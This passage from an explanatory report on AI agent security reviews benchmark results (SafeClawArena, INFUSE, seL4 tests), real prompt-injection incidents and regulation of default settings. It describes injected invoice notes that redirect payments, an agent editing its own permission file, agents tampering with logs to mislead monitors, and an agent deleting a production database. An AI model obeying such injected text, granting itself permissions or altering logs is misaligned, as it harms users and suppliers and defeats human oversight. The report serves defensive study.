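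This disagreement is a good reason to use more than one scanner, but it does not show that their misses are independent. Scanners would also disagree often if many of their warnings were false alarms. The final verdicts came from a language model that had the scanners' results, so they cannot be used to measure how many malicious skills got past every scanner. Koc and colleagues call these verdicts a "silver standard" and plan to have people check some of the disputed cases.

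More scanners also produce more warnings to review. Blocking every skill with a suspicious or malicious verdict would remove about 38% of the marketplace. Many of those skills may be legitimate, because SkillSpector often warns that a skill could do serious damage, not that its author intends any.

Filters that block dangerous commands share a more obvious weakness. They have to judge what a command will do from its text, and two filters that judge it in the same way will make the same mistakes. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI got past the command filters of ten of the eleven agents it examined. Only Continue blocked everything the firm tried. A sandbox does not depend on judging a command's text, so it is a better second layer than another filter. Filters may still be worth having against accidents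 and less skilled attackers, though Adversa AI's result does not show how often they stop either.

Some systems use a second language model to check the first one's inputs or proposed actions, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends having a secondary agent check new tasks against policy. If the two models are the same, or were trained on similar data, wording that deceives one may deceive the other. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that attackers have also got past detectors of injected instructions by adapting to them, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always be able to do so. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using such detectors in addition to fixed limits on what the agent can do, because they can still reduce the number of successful attacks.

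A guard model may be more useful if it receives different information from the model it checks. For the invoice assistant, a guard could receive only the bookkeeper's request and the proposed tool call. An instruction hidden in an invoice could not then directly influence the guard, even if both models had the same weakness.

Safeguards can also fail together because they share components, as OpenAI's supposedly separate test runs did when its models reached Hugging Face. Logs are a common example in agent frameworks. A compromised agent that can change its own log can mislead both the program monitoring it and the person who reads it later. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends preventing agents from writing to the logs and using several independent monitoring systems whose results operators can compare.

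### The person who approves

Human approval may be a weak final layer, even though a person's mistakes should differ from a model's. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its requests, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that people may ignore requests or click through them, which creates "the illusion of oversight". The Forum adds that reviewing every output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel.

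People who approve most of an agent's requests may still be reviewing them carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and its user approves 93%. The 70 refused requests could include all ten harmful ones or none of them, so the approval rate does not show how well the review works as a safeguard. A company could test this by inserting harmless requests that a careful reviewer ought to refuse and counting how many people approve them.

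Fatigue also makes errors cluster. A reviewer who has stopped reading is likely to miss every harmful request in that session, so a second prompt about the same action adds little. Other safeguards may even make reviewers less careful, if reviewers assume those safeguards would already have blocked anything dangerous.

The reviewer may also rely on the same false information as the agent. If the bookkeeper checks a draft payment against the invoice, she will catch a misread decimal point or a supplier the assistant mixed up with another, but not a forged invoice, because the draft matches it. Comparing the draft with the original purchase order, or phoning the supplier on a number from the ledger, would reveal the forgery. These checks take longer, so the company would probably reserve them for new suppliers and large amounts.

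Someone also has to make sure that the agent asks for approval. In the PocketOS case, nobody could refuse the deletion because neither Cursor nor Railway stopped it to request approval. The Australian Signals Directorate says that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Crane wants hosting companies to require confirmation of destructive actions through a step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message.

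Railway's 48-hour delay gives people two days to notice a mistake, so nobody has to judge a request correctly the moment it arrives. The invoice assistant's drafts work in a similar way. A delay helps only with actions that someone can still cancel or reverse, so it cannot protect a confidential file that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

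## How much do these measures help when they are tested?

Researchers usually test a safeguard such as CaMeL or Progent by itself, but an owner installs a whole framework, with a mixture of safeguards and gaps, and connects it to a model. In June 2026, Niu and colleagues published SafeClawArena, a benchmark that tests frameworks and models together. This is the test in which they planted marked credentials and found that malicious plugins always succeeded on frameworks without hardening.

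### How SafeClawArena works

Niu and colleagues compared the parts of an agent framework with those of an ordinary computer, then identified the protections the agent's parts lacked.

| Part of an ordinary computer | Counterpart in an agent framework | Missing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Software repository | Skill marketplace | Signed packages, review and sandboxing |
| A program's private memory | The model's prompt | Separation between sources |
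| Files on disk | The agent's memory files | Access control and checks for tampering |
| Installed applications | Skills | A sandbox and separate permissions for each |
| Extensions loaded into a program | Plugins | Signing and reduced privileges |
| Channels between programs | Connections to email and chat | Proof of who is making a request |
| Security log | The gateway's log | Removal of secrets and limits on who can read it |
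| Commands kept apart from data | Text from files and emails in the prompt | Separation of instructions from data |

These gaps led to five principles, including least privilege and the separation of instructions from data. Process isolation prevents one program from reading or changing another's working memory. Persistent-state protection prevents stored memories, settings and logs from being tampered with or revealing secrets. Cross-boundary mediation requires that a service receiving an action from the agent can identify who asked for it.

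The 406 tasks cover four kinds of attack. In 100 of them, the agent uses a malicious skill or plugin. In the others, the attacker tampers with the agent's memory or settings (60 tasks), tries to make it leak credentials (146), or injects an instruction into a document the user has asked it to read (100).

Niu and colleagues used the real frameworks but simulated Google's office services. A program scored each outcome by searching nine kinds of output for the planted credentials, without a language model as a judge. For attacks on memory, it checked whether the planted instruction survived a restart and affected the next conversation. For prompt injection, it compared the agent's action with the user's request.

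This makes the scoring consistent, but the benchmark defines attacks broadly. In 11 tasks, the user asks to see the project's settings, and the agent loses marks if it displays the passwords, even though some owners would say it did what they asked.

### What changed when the framework or the model changed

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with each model on each framework.

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
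|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |
| Average | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

NemoClaw runs the gateway and the agent's tools under separate user accounts. This lowered the average by only 1.8 percentage points, probably because it does not limit which files or tools each skill can use. SeClaw lowered the average by 18.6 points. It has partial versions of eight of the eleven defences that Niu and colleagues looked for, including a sandbox, checks on skills and a filter for incoming text.

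With GPT-5.4 running on OpenClaw, 69.7% of attacks succeeded. Switching the framework to SeClaw reduced this to 21.9%, and so did keeping OpenClaw and switching the model to Claude Opus 4.6. Making both changes reduced it only slightly further, to 20.9%. If the two improvements had been independent, the rate would have fallen to about 7%.

The results for each kind of attack help explain why the improvements did not add up. SeClaw protected Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro much better against malicious skills and plugins, but more attacks of every other kind succeeded.

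| Kind of attack | Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw to SeClaw | Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw to SeClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Skills and plugins | 67.0% to 34.0% | 54.0% to 18.0% |
| Memory and settings | 53.3% to 61.7% | 10.0% to 31.7% |
| Credential leaks | 32.2% to 41.1% | 8.2% to 17.1% |
| Prompt injection | 58.0% to 71.0% | 17.0% to 23.0% |

Some of these increases may be due to chance. Gemini's increase for memory and settings, for example, is five more tasks out of 60. The result for credential leaks also depends on the measure. Niu and colleagues write that Gemini did worse on two kinds of attack, memory and prompt injection, but its attack rate rose for leaks too. A separate score that gives more weight to serious leaks improved for both models on SeClaw.

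Niu and colleagues suggest that SeClaw closed one route for leaks and opened another. On OpenClaw, an agent writes notifications as free text and can leave out a password. SeClaw's notification tool requires the agent to fill in set fields, and some models put the real password in them. GPT-5.4 had been leaking passwords in free text, so it benefited from the change, whereas Gemini had often left them out. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by changing only the tool.

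### Removed features and installed defences

SeClaw blocked all 20 plugin attacks by refusing to load plugins that came with skills. Six of the ten attacks on settings also failed because SeClaw lacks the settings they target. On average, about 217 attacks succeeded on OpenClaw and 142 on SeClaw. The missing features account for 20 to 26 of the roughly 75 attacks that SeClaw prevented, or about a quarter to a third.

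The missing features explain a larger share of the improvement for some models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 25 fewer times on SeClaw than on OpenClaw, and the missing features explain nearly all of that drop. For Opus, they hid a decline in security, because without the 20 plugin tasks the attack success rate rose from about 18% on OpenClaw to 22% on SeClaw.

Removing a feature is a legitimate defence, and an owner who never uses plugins loses nothing when they are removed. But SafeClawArena's 406 tasks all test security, so they do not measure how much ordinary work SeClaw's users have to give up.

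Niu and colleagues also compared OpenClaw with SeClaw on the attacks that each defence should stop. In the categories covered by SeClaw's scan of skill contents, the attack success rate was 66 points lower with SeClaw, mostly because SeClaw does not load the plugins. The rate was 28 points lower for attacks covered by limits on what skills may do, and 12 points lower for those covered by checks for credentials in the agent's output. The difference was only 6 points for attacks covered by a second model that filters incoming text, and only 1 point for those covered by the defence meant to protect the agent's memory.

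These figures do not isolate the effect of each defence, because the researchers never switched the defences on and off individually. SeClaw also differs from OpenClaw in other ways; for example, it clears the model's context between tasks. The figure for the memory defence is still informative, because SeClaw had that defence running and nearly as many memory attacks succeeded as against OpenClaw.

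One of SeClaw's records created a new risk. The gateways in all three frameworks hide recognised credentials on screen but write them in full to a log file, which the agent can read later. SeClaw's records are more detailed, so they can expose more. On the ten tasks that test this weakness, Opus scored 0.91 out of 1 on SeClaw and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03. Whether the secrets leaked depended almost entirely on the model. Removing the credentials from the log would have avoided that dependence.

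### Separating isolation from permissions

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested isolation and least privilege separately. seL4 is a small operating system kernel whose developers have proved mathematically that it enforces its access rules in certain configurations. It uses capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that Hardy favoured. Alhindi ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on seL4 and gave it banking and messaging tasks from AgentDojo.

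| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed, with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, with every function available | 48% | 68% |
| Isolated, with only the functions the task needs | 7% | 58% |

Isolation alone made little difference. Without it, 52% of attacks succeeded, and the four-point gap between the rates with and without isolation probably reflects ordinary variation in the model's answers. An isolated agent that can call every function can still send money or messages to an attacker. Removing the functions the task did not need prevented most of these attacks.

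Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that attempted every step of each attack, to imitate an attacker who had taken over the agent's code. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when every function was available and in 67 when only the necessary functions were. A more robust model would not have changed either number, because no model was involved.

Every attack that got through the restricted set-up used functions the user's task needed. About half of the successful attacks on the model used the payment function to send money to the attacker, because permission to pay does not limit who can be paid. CaMeL and Progent can check the recipient, but seL4 alone cannot.

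These results come from favourable conditions. Alhindi took each task's permissions from AgentDojo's own solution, and a company granting permissions before it knew the task would probably allow more. The drop in completed tasks was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real one. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports results for permissions that a model predicted from the user's request. These permissions prevented about 93% of the attacks that had succeeded against an older agent, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the prediction had left out.

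### A test with invoices

Alhindi also built a team of five agents that does much the same work as the invoice assistant. One agent reads supplier email, another checks invoices against orders and receipts, a third approves payments and a fourth makes them. A coordinator divides up the work and keeps the bank's list of payees.

Before running anything, Alhindi traced which agents could pass text to which others and found that the team as a whole broke Meta's Rule of Two, which advises against combining untrusted input, private data and the power to act. Each agent satisfied the rule on its own, but text passed between agents could let an email influence one that had access to private data and could change the bank's records.

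The experiment then tested the prediction with an email from a supplier's usual address, containing a genuine invoice and a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the account. No money went missing, because the team had already approved the invoices with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the attacker.

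Alhindi replaced the email-reading agent with an ordinary program that returned only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. The invoice assistant could use the same remedy if its suppliers' invoices were regular enough for such a program to read. The program would still pass on a false total, so someone would have to compare the total with the order. The remedy would not suit an agent that has to understand a whole message, such as one that answers customers' complaints.

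### Later tests and newer models

All five models tested in SafeClawArena now have successors. Later tests cover some of these successors, but none of those tests uses the newest models to repeat SafeClawArena's comparison of frameworks.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing software and setting up servers. Without added defences, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, as judged by a language model. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a necessary part of the job. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so an owner who checked only whether the work was done would usually have noticed nothing wrong.

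The framework mattered here too. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in a simple framework and repeated them in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Only 102, or 22%, succeeded again. Some would probably have failed on a second attempt in the original framework, so the drop overstates the effect of changing frameworks.

INFUSE found less benefit from system-level controls than Alhindi's test did. On a set of especially effective attacks, explicit written warnings about injected instructions reduced the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. A model trained to resist injection did better than adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent, which had no clear effect. One likely reason these two controls showed no clear effect is that the INFUSE agent had only one tool, a shell. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL's design assumes tools with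 clear meanings, such as one for payments and another for email. A policy that permits the shell permits nearly everything unless someone also writes rules for individual commands.

Some newer models resist simple attacks very well. In a trial for the least-privilege auditing paper, GPT-5.2 followed none of 20 injected instructions, even with no defence in place. The trial was too small to be conclusive, because an agent that followed 5% of such instructions would still have a 36% chance of following none of the 20. The paper concludes that its 93% reduction applies to older, more easily deceived agents.

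Attacks designed for current agents still succeed more often. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) built a benchmark from attacks collected by an automated tester. These attacks succeeded against Codex 65% of the time and against Claude Code more than 20% of the time, although Claude Code also completed less of its ordinary work than other frameworks did. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on models from every provider tested, including Google's Gemini 4. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but one working attack is enough to show that a model is not immune.

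### Eleven attacks on real products

Benchmarks use attacks and workplaces that researchers invented. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead reviews eleven attacks on real products and identifies the security principles each one broke. Christodorescu and colleagues published an earlier version of the review in December 2025.

The review uses five principles: least privilege, complete mediation, secure information flow (restricting where data may go), tamper resistance (protecting the parts that enforce security), and allowance for human error. The review's table lists information flow for all eleven attacks, so only the other principles appear here.

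| What happened | Other principles broken |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot put private data into a link that sent it to an attacker when clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a coding agent, made its files publicly accessible | Least privilege |
| Devin revealed stored secrets | Least privilege |
| Cursor leaked credentials after reading a support ticket | Least privilege |
| Claude Code sent out a programmer's secrets | Least privilege |
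| An agent operating a computer ran a harmful command from a web page | Least privilege, allowance for human error |
| ChatGPT's Mac app stored a false memory and sent out later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp, a coding agent, changed its own settings and ran unauthorised commands | Tamper resistance |
| An uploaded file let an attacker take over a DeepSeek account | Complete mediation |
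| Output from a model took control of a user's terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator copied a user's personal details to an attacker's page | Allowance for human error |

Amp could edit the file listing the commands it could run without asking, so a deceived agent could grant itself permission. The review recommends preventing the agent from changing that file and requiring a person to approve any change. OpenClaw made a similar correction by limiting which of its settings an agent could change.

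The classifications involve judgement, and the review's table and text sometimes differ. For the ChatGPT memory attack, only the text lists least privilege, because the app could contact any server regardless of what the user had asked for. For the Cursor attack, the text adds complete mediation and tamper resistance to the principles in the table. Least privilege therefore played a part in six of the eleven attacks according to the table, or seven according to the text.

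The review shows that familiar principles describe these failures well, but it can't show how often applying them would prevent attacks. It includes only attacks that worked and doesn't compare them with products that broke the same principles and stayed safe, or followed them and failed anyway. The selection is also narrow, since ten of the eleven cases come from the published work of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who is also an author of the 2025 version. Information flow is broad enough to cover every case, so it gives a developer little help in choosing what to fix first.

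Testing can also show that a plausible defence does not work. Someone reviewing the memory attacks in SafeClawArena after the fact would probably have recommended protecting stored memories, yet SeClaw had a defence for that purpose and it barely changed the result. The retrospective review acknowledges that several of its remedies are incomplete. For example, it calls information flow control for ChatGPT Operator an open problem, and warns that requiring confirmation for every page the agent visits would shift the burden to the user.

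### Would a robust model be enough?

Some evidence supports relying on the model. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (2026), Irarrázaval describes inviting strangers to email an OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few written security rules. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none obtained the secrets. The result made Irarrázaval less worried about prompt injection.

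The same model on the same framework was less secure in SafeClawArena, where 17% of prompt injections succeeded. The two tests involved different problems. Irarrázaval's assistant had instructions not to answer emails, and after about 500 of them it noted in its memory that they looked like a security exercise. At first it also read emails in batches, so an obvious attack made it suspicious of the next message. In SafeClawArena, the user asked the agent to work on a particular document, and the injected text often looked like part of the office's procedures. An invoice assistant would encounter both kinds of message, but the second is harder to reject because the assistant's job is to read invoices and act on them.

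A model can also resist one attack and fail against another. Opus recognised and refused to obey one malicious skill, which claimed that an earlier security check had authorised it to display passwords. Two other models obeyed it. But when skills came with a harmful program and the user asked the agent to run it, Opus did so in 16 of 20 tasks on NemoClaw, compared with 8 for GPT-5.4. Niu and colleagues attribute this to Opus's better instruction-following, which is normally a strength.

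The plugin attacks are the clearest evidence against relying on the model alone, because they bypass it. A more robust model also would not secure an unprotected control page or limit a credential that grants too much access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that users' requests are often ambiguous, so even a well-behaved model can misjudge what the user has authorised. An attacker can also change the model's behaviour by rewording a request, whereas an explicit rule can block a prohibited action regardless of the wording.

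These arguments show that some controls have to be outside the model, but not that every control is worth its drawbacks. CaMeL can stop an agent from doing a large share of its harmless work, and its benefit shrinks as models resist more of the attacks it would have stopped. The case for limits on payments, credentials and plugins is stronger because those limits also apply to mistakes, stolen accounts and malicious code.

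The choice of model also matters. With OpenClaw unchanged, the success rate ranged from 21.9% to 69.7% depending on the model. Even on SeClaw, it ranged from 20.9% to 52.2%. The argument that developers should treat the model as untrusted concerns where to place the final check on an action, and the paper that makes it accepts that a robust model lets fewer attacks reach that check.

The best choice of model can also depend on the framework. GPT-5.4 was one of the two least secure models on OpenClaw and NemoClaw but almost matched Opus on SeClaw, where Gemini 3 Flash came last. An owner who changes the model or the framework therefore needs to test the new combination, because good results with the old one may not carry over.

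## Who is responsible for safe settings, the maker or the user?

Few owners can test a model and a framework together before using them, so most rely on the framework's default settings. Makers have often defended permissive settings against researchers' criticism. OpenClaw says that running commands without approval is intentional, ServiceNow confirmed that it intended its agents to find one another, and CrewAI at first pointed to its documentation.

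### The case for permissive defaults

An agent needs access to be useful. If the invoice assistant cannot open the mailbox or the ledger, the bookkeeper has to do the work. Restrictions that stop attackers can also stop ordinary tasks, as happened in tests of CaMeL. The Frontier Model Forum warns that narrowing what an agent can do may make it less usable, and leaves deployers to weigh security against usability.

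A personal assistant also has one trusted owner, so unlike the shared computers of the 1970s, it does not have to protect users from one another. Someone who runs an agent on their own machine can already delete every file on it and knows better than the maker which files matter. Users differ in skill and in how much risk they accept, as the Forum notes, so a default strict enough for a beginner may hinder an expert.

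Approval prompts annoy people, and people who receive too many stop reading them. An owner may eventually turn off every check, which leaves less protection than a milder default would have given.

Finally, OpenClaw's documentation states the risks. The project publishes its trust model and provides a command that audits an installation's settings, along with stricter settings that owners can copy. The maintainers of a free project can argue that they owe users an honest description of the software, and that users are responsible for the rest.

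### The case for strict defaults

The last argument works only if people read the documentation and act on it. There is little direct evidence on how many agent owners change their settings, but MongoDB's history is discouraging, since the number of open databases grew despite years of warnings. OpenClaw's documentation also gives owners a reason to leave the settings alone. Its security page includes the line "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape", although those defaults let the agent run any command without asking.

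An example with invented numbers shows how much a default can matter. Suppose 10,000 people install an agent, and 3,000 of them have a good reason to let it run commands without approval. If the default allows this and 10% of the other 7,000 turn it off, 6,300 people take a risk that brings them no benefit. If the default requires approval, the 3,000 have to change a setting, and some of the others will change it too, out of annoyance. If 30% of those 7,000 do, 2,100 people take the needless risk.

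In this example, the strict default loses its advantage only if nine in ten people who don't need the permission grant it anyway. That might happen if users had to choose between constant prompts and none. A maker who wants people to keep a strict default therefore has to offer something in between, such as a sandbox or a list of approved commands.

Strict defaults do not protect people who deliberately loosen them, as many owners of exposed OpenClaw gateways did. But people who used the project's Docker settings may not have known they had a choice.

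The argument about a single trusted owner weakens as teams adopt the software. OpenClaw's documentation once described a personal assistant for one user. It now covers teams too, but still calls running commands without approval a "trusted single-operator default", even though a team that shares a gateway gets the same setting. Everyone who can message the agent shares its authority to use tools. On a few workplace chat services, OpenClaw accepts messages from any workspace member by default, which could include a new contractor.

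A company may end up with such a tool without deciding to adopt it. In *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data*, Forrester did not expect OpenClaw to enter large companies immediately, but noted that employees keep finding ways to make their work easier. An employee who connects a personal assistant to the company's chat service also brings in default settings that the assistant's makers chose for a different situation.

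Other people are also at risk, and the owner cannot accept that risk on their behalf. If someone steals the invoice company's mailbox, its suppliers lose their privacy, though they never chose the assistant or its settings. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, car rental firms lost their bookings.

Makers can also correct a setting for everyone at once, as Microsoft did when it turned on the Windows firewall by default. They know what each setting does, while the owner knows what the agent is for. This favours having the maker ship restrictive settings and the owner loosen only those that a job requires. The maker should also make those changes easy and narrow, because an owner who can find only one switch that loosens everything will probably use it.

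### What official and industry bodies advise

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies is stricter than most current practice. The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a company might simplify or drop the process instead.

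Under this advice, the invoice company should not let an agent handle payments, but it might let one sort incoming mail by supplier if the mail contained nothing sensitive. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions. An agent restricted to low-risk tasks would not take such actions, so the agencies seem to expect that some organisations will use agents for riskier tasks.

The agencies recommend that an agent, by default, stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. They want organisations to give agents little access at first, increase it in stages, and reduce it after failures. Until standards and testing methods mature, they would put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency.

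The agencies address their advice on secure design mainly to developers, and their advice on secure deployment, including most of the advice on defaults, to vendors and operators. An operator who receives a framework with permissive settings therefore has to correct them, even if the developer should have chosen safer ones. The guidance is written for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, so it offers little to someone running an assistant at home.

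The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, later issued a similar warning. In August, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the agency had urged organisations to use sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a shared responsibility. Model developers should anticipate how people will use their models and defend against prompt injection. Deployers should apply sandboxing, least privilege, monitoring and logging. Outside services that agents use, such as online shops, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant, and the Forum wants others to give them the knowledge to do this safely.

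The makers of agent frameworks belong to a fifth group, which the Forum calls "tooling and harness providers". The Forum defines this group in its list but gives it no task there. This is a significant gap because these makers choose the default settings. The Forum also holds that security guidance should match the parts of a system that each group controls. By that standard, framework makers are responsible for the defaults.

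The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helped write the joint guidance, puts more of the burden on makers in its broader Secure by Design work. It wants software companies to take responsibility for their customers' security instead of leaving customers to configure products safely. Many companies publish a hardening guide, which lists the settings customers should change to secure a product. CISA would rather they deliver a secure product with a loosening guide, which explains the risks of relaxing each setting.

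OpenClaw secures some settings by default and leaves others to the owner. Its gateway normally accepts only local connections, and an owner who wants to open it can follow a checklist of the risks, which resembles a loosening guide. For commands, OpenClaw instead offers "hardened baselines", ready-made settings that restrict the agent's tools, among other things. An owner has to find and apply these, which is the arrangement CISA wants to replace.

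Secure by Design is harder to apply to an agent than to a database, because a database that accepts only local connections still works, while an agent with no permissions does nothing. A maker can't determine the right permissions without knowing the agent's job, but it can give the agent read-only access at first and have the agent request the rest. None of this advice is binding by itself, so a maker who disagrees can ignore it.

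### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes secure defaults a legal duty for many products. It applies to hardware and software that connect to a device or network and requires manufacturers to supply them with "a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset a product to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise for a custom-made product.

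Several other requirements address failures in agent frameworks. A product must prevent unauthorised access, which an open control page does not do. It must protect its configuration from changes the user has not authorised, which is relevant to agents that can edit their own settings. It must also limit the effects of an incident.

Manufacturers must keep a list of a product's software components, which could help them find out whether the product contains a compromised library such as LiteLLM. However, they only have to list the components the product uses directly, so LiteLLM might not appear if one of those components installed it.

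The Act does not specify whether an agent must ask before running a command. Its requirements depend on the manufacturer's assessment of the product's risks. A manufacturer could have a good argument that a sandbox makes approval unnecessary, but would find it harder to defend unrestricted commands by saying that customers prefer them. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance, manufacturers have to judge risks against the level of security the law requires, regardless of their own tolerance for risk, commercial strategy or the cost. If they cannot reduce a risk enough, they may have to change what the product does.

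Under the Act, a maker who publishes a thorough warning must still ship the product with a secure default. The Act separately requires instructions for setting up the product safely and a description of foreseeable uses, including misuse, that could create serious risks.

The Act has been in force since December 2024, but the duty to report serious problems began on 11 September 2026. The main obligations, including secure defaults, begin on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

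The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists the reporting deadlines for manufacturers. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe incident has affected a product's security, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. A manufacturer can be required to report an attack made possible by a poor default more than a year before it is required to improve the default.

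### Which agent products does the Act cover?

Whether the Act covers a piece of software depends mainly on where it runs and whether anyone makes money from it. According to Orrick, the Act covers software that users install or otherwise operate themselves, but usually not software that they only access remotely. Free open-source software is normally outside the main rules if its makers do not earn money from it.

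The Act also has a category called open-source software stewards, which covers foundations, companies and other organisations that give sustained support to free software meant for commercial use, without selling it. According to the European Commission, stewards must adopt a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, but they do not face fines.

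The table shows how these rules would probably apply to different agent products.

| Product | Probable treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| A paid assistant that users install on their own computers | The seller has all of a manufacturer's duties |
| A free open-source framework published by an individual who earns nothing from it | Outside the Act |
| A free open-source framework supported by a foundation and meant for commercial use | The foundation has a steward's duties |
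| A free open-source version of a framework that a company also sells | A steward's duties for the free version and a manufacturer's for the paid one |
| A paid product built on a free framework | The seller has a manufacturer's duties and must check the framework |
| An agent that runs only on its provider's servers | Usually outside the Act, though a separate EU directive covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers |

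A remote service that works with installed software counts as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for the service's design and the product needs it for one of its functions. If a coding agent relies on a model run by the same company, the Act would probably cover that model service. It probably would not cover the model service when a framework connects to another company's model, because the framework's maker did not design that service.

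OpenClaw is free and has a foundation, which would probably count as a steward if it does not make money from the software. It would then have no legal duty to deliver secure defaults, however many people use OpenClaw. Using the software to sell other services could change that, but a donation link on its website would not, unless donations were in effect the price of using the software.

This exemption protects volunteers from obligations they could not afford to meet. Orrick notes that people who contribute code without controlling releases are not responsible either. However, this means an insecure default in a free framework can reach thousands of people even though no one has a duty to correct it. A company that builds a paid product on the framework takes on that duty, so its customers should get safer settings than people who download the original.

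Orrick reports that variants of a product with different components, configurations or functions count as separate products, so a manufacturer has to consider each one. If a company sold a framework that accepted all connections when installed in a container, it could not excuse that default by pointing out that the normal installation accepts only local connections. An update can also count as a new product if it significantly changes the security risk. Allowing all commands by default, as OpenClaw began to do in April 2026, might qualify if a commercial manufacturer did it after the main duties begin.

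Agent frameworks are not named among the products that face a stricter check before sale, such as browsers, password managers and operating systems. Only a product's core function determines its category, so an agent that can open web pages would not necessarily count as a browser. Most makers of agent frameworks will therefore probably assess their own products.

The EU's AI Act is also binding, but it has less to do with default settings for ordinary office agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines an accounting agent that reads PDF invoices, checks them against orders and triggers payments. The paper finds that data protection law applies to the personal information the agent handles, and that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply if the agent assesses people's creditworthiness. It argues that limits on a high-risk agent's permissions have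 to be outside the model. As of April 2026, the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

### Standards in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on agents throughout 2026, and the results so far are voluntary. On 12 January, it asked companies, academics and security researchers how to develop and deploy agents securely (CADE, *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*). In February, it launched a programme to develop technical standards for agents, covering security, identity and how different systems work together (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026).

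NIST's autumn publications dealt with parts of the problem. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series on how agents identify themselves and receive authorisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft set of common terms for attacks and defences, which NIST intends as a basis for later standards and guides.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives more practical advice, such as monitoring for unexpected activity and checking containment before an agent resumes work. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also suit companies that deploy such agents. They cover incidents defined as significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The deletion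 of PocketOS's database would probably qualify, but a payment caused by prompt injection would not, so the practices address only part of what can go wrong with an agent in use.

None of these publications requires a framework's maker to choose particular settings, but they could still affect makers through their customers. The law firm Pillsbury suggests that NIST's programme may lead to guidance that influences purchasing requirements, companies' checks on their suppliers and what regulators expect. If a seller agrees in a contract to follow a voluntary standard, the standard becomes binding on that seller.

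The Cyber Resilience Act also leaves buyers free to demand more than the legal minimum. The invoice company could make secure defaults a condition of buying an assistant, without waiting for December 2027. If it downloads a free one instead, it has no seller to negotiate with, so someone at the company has to check the settings.
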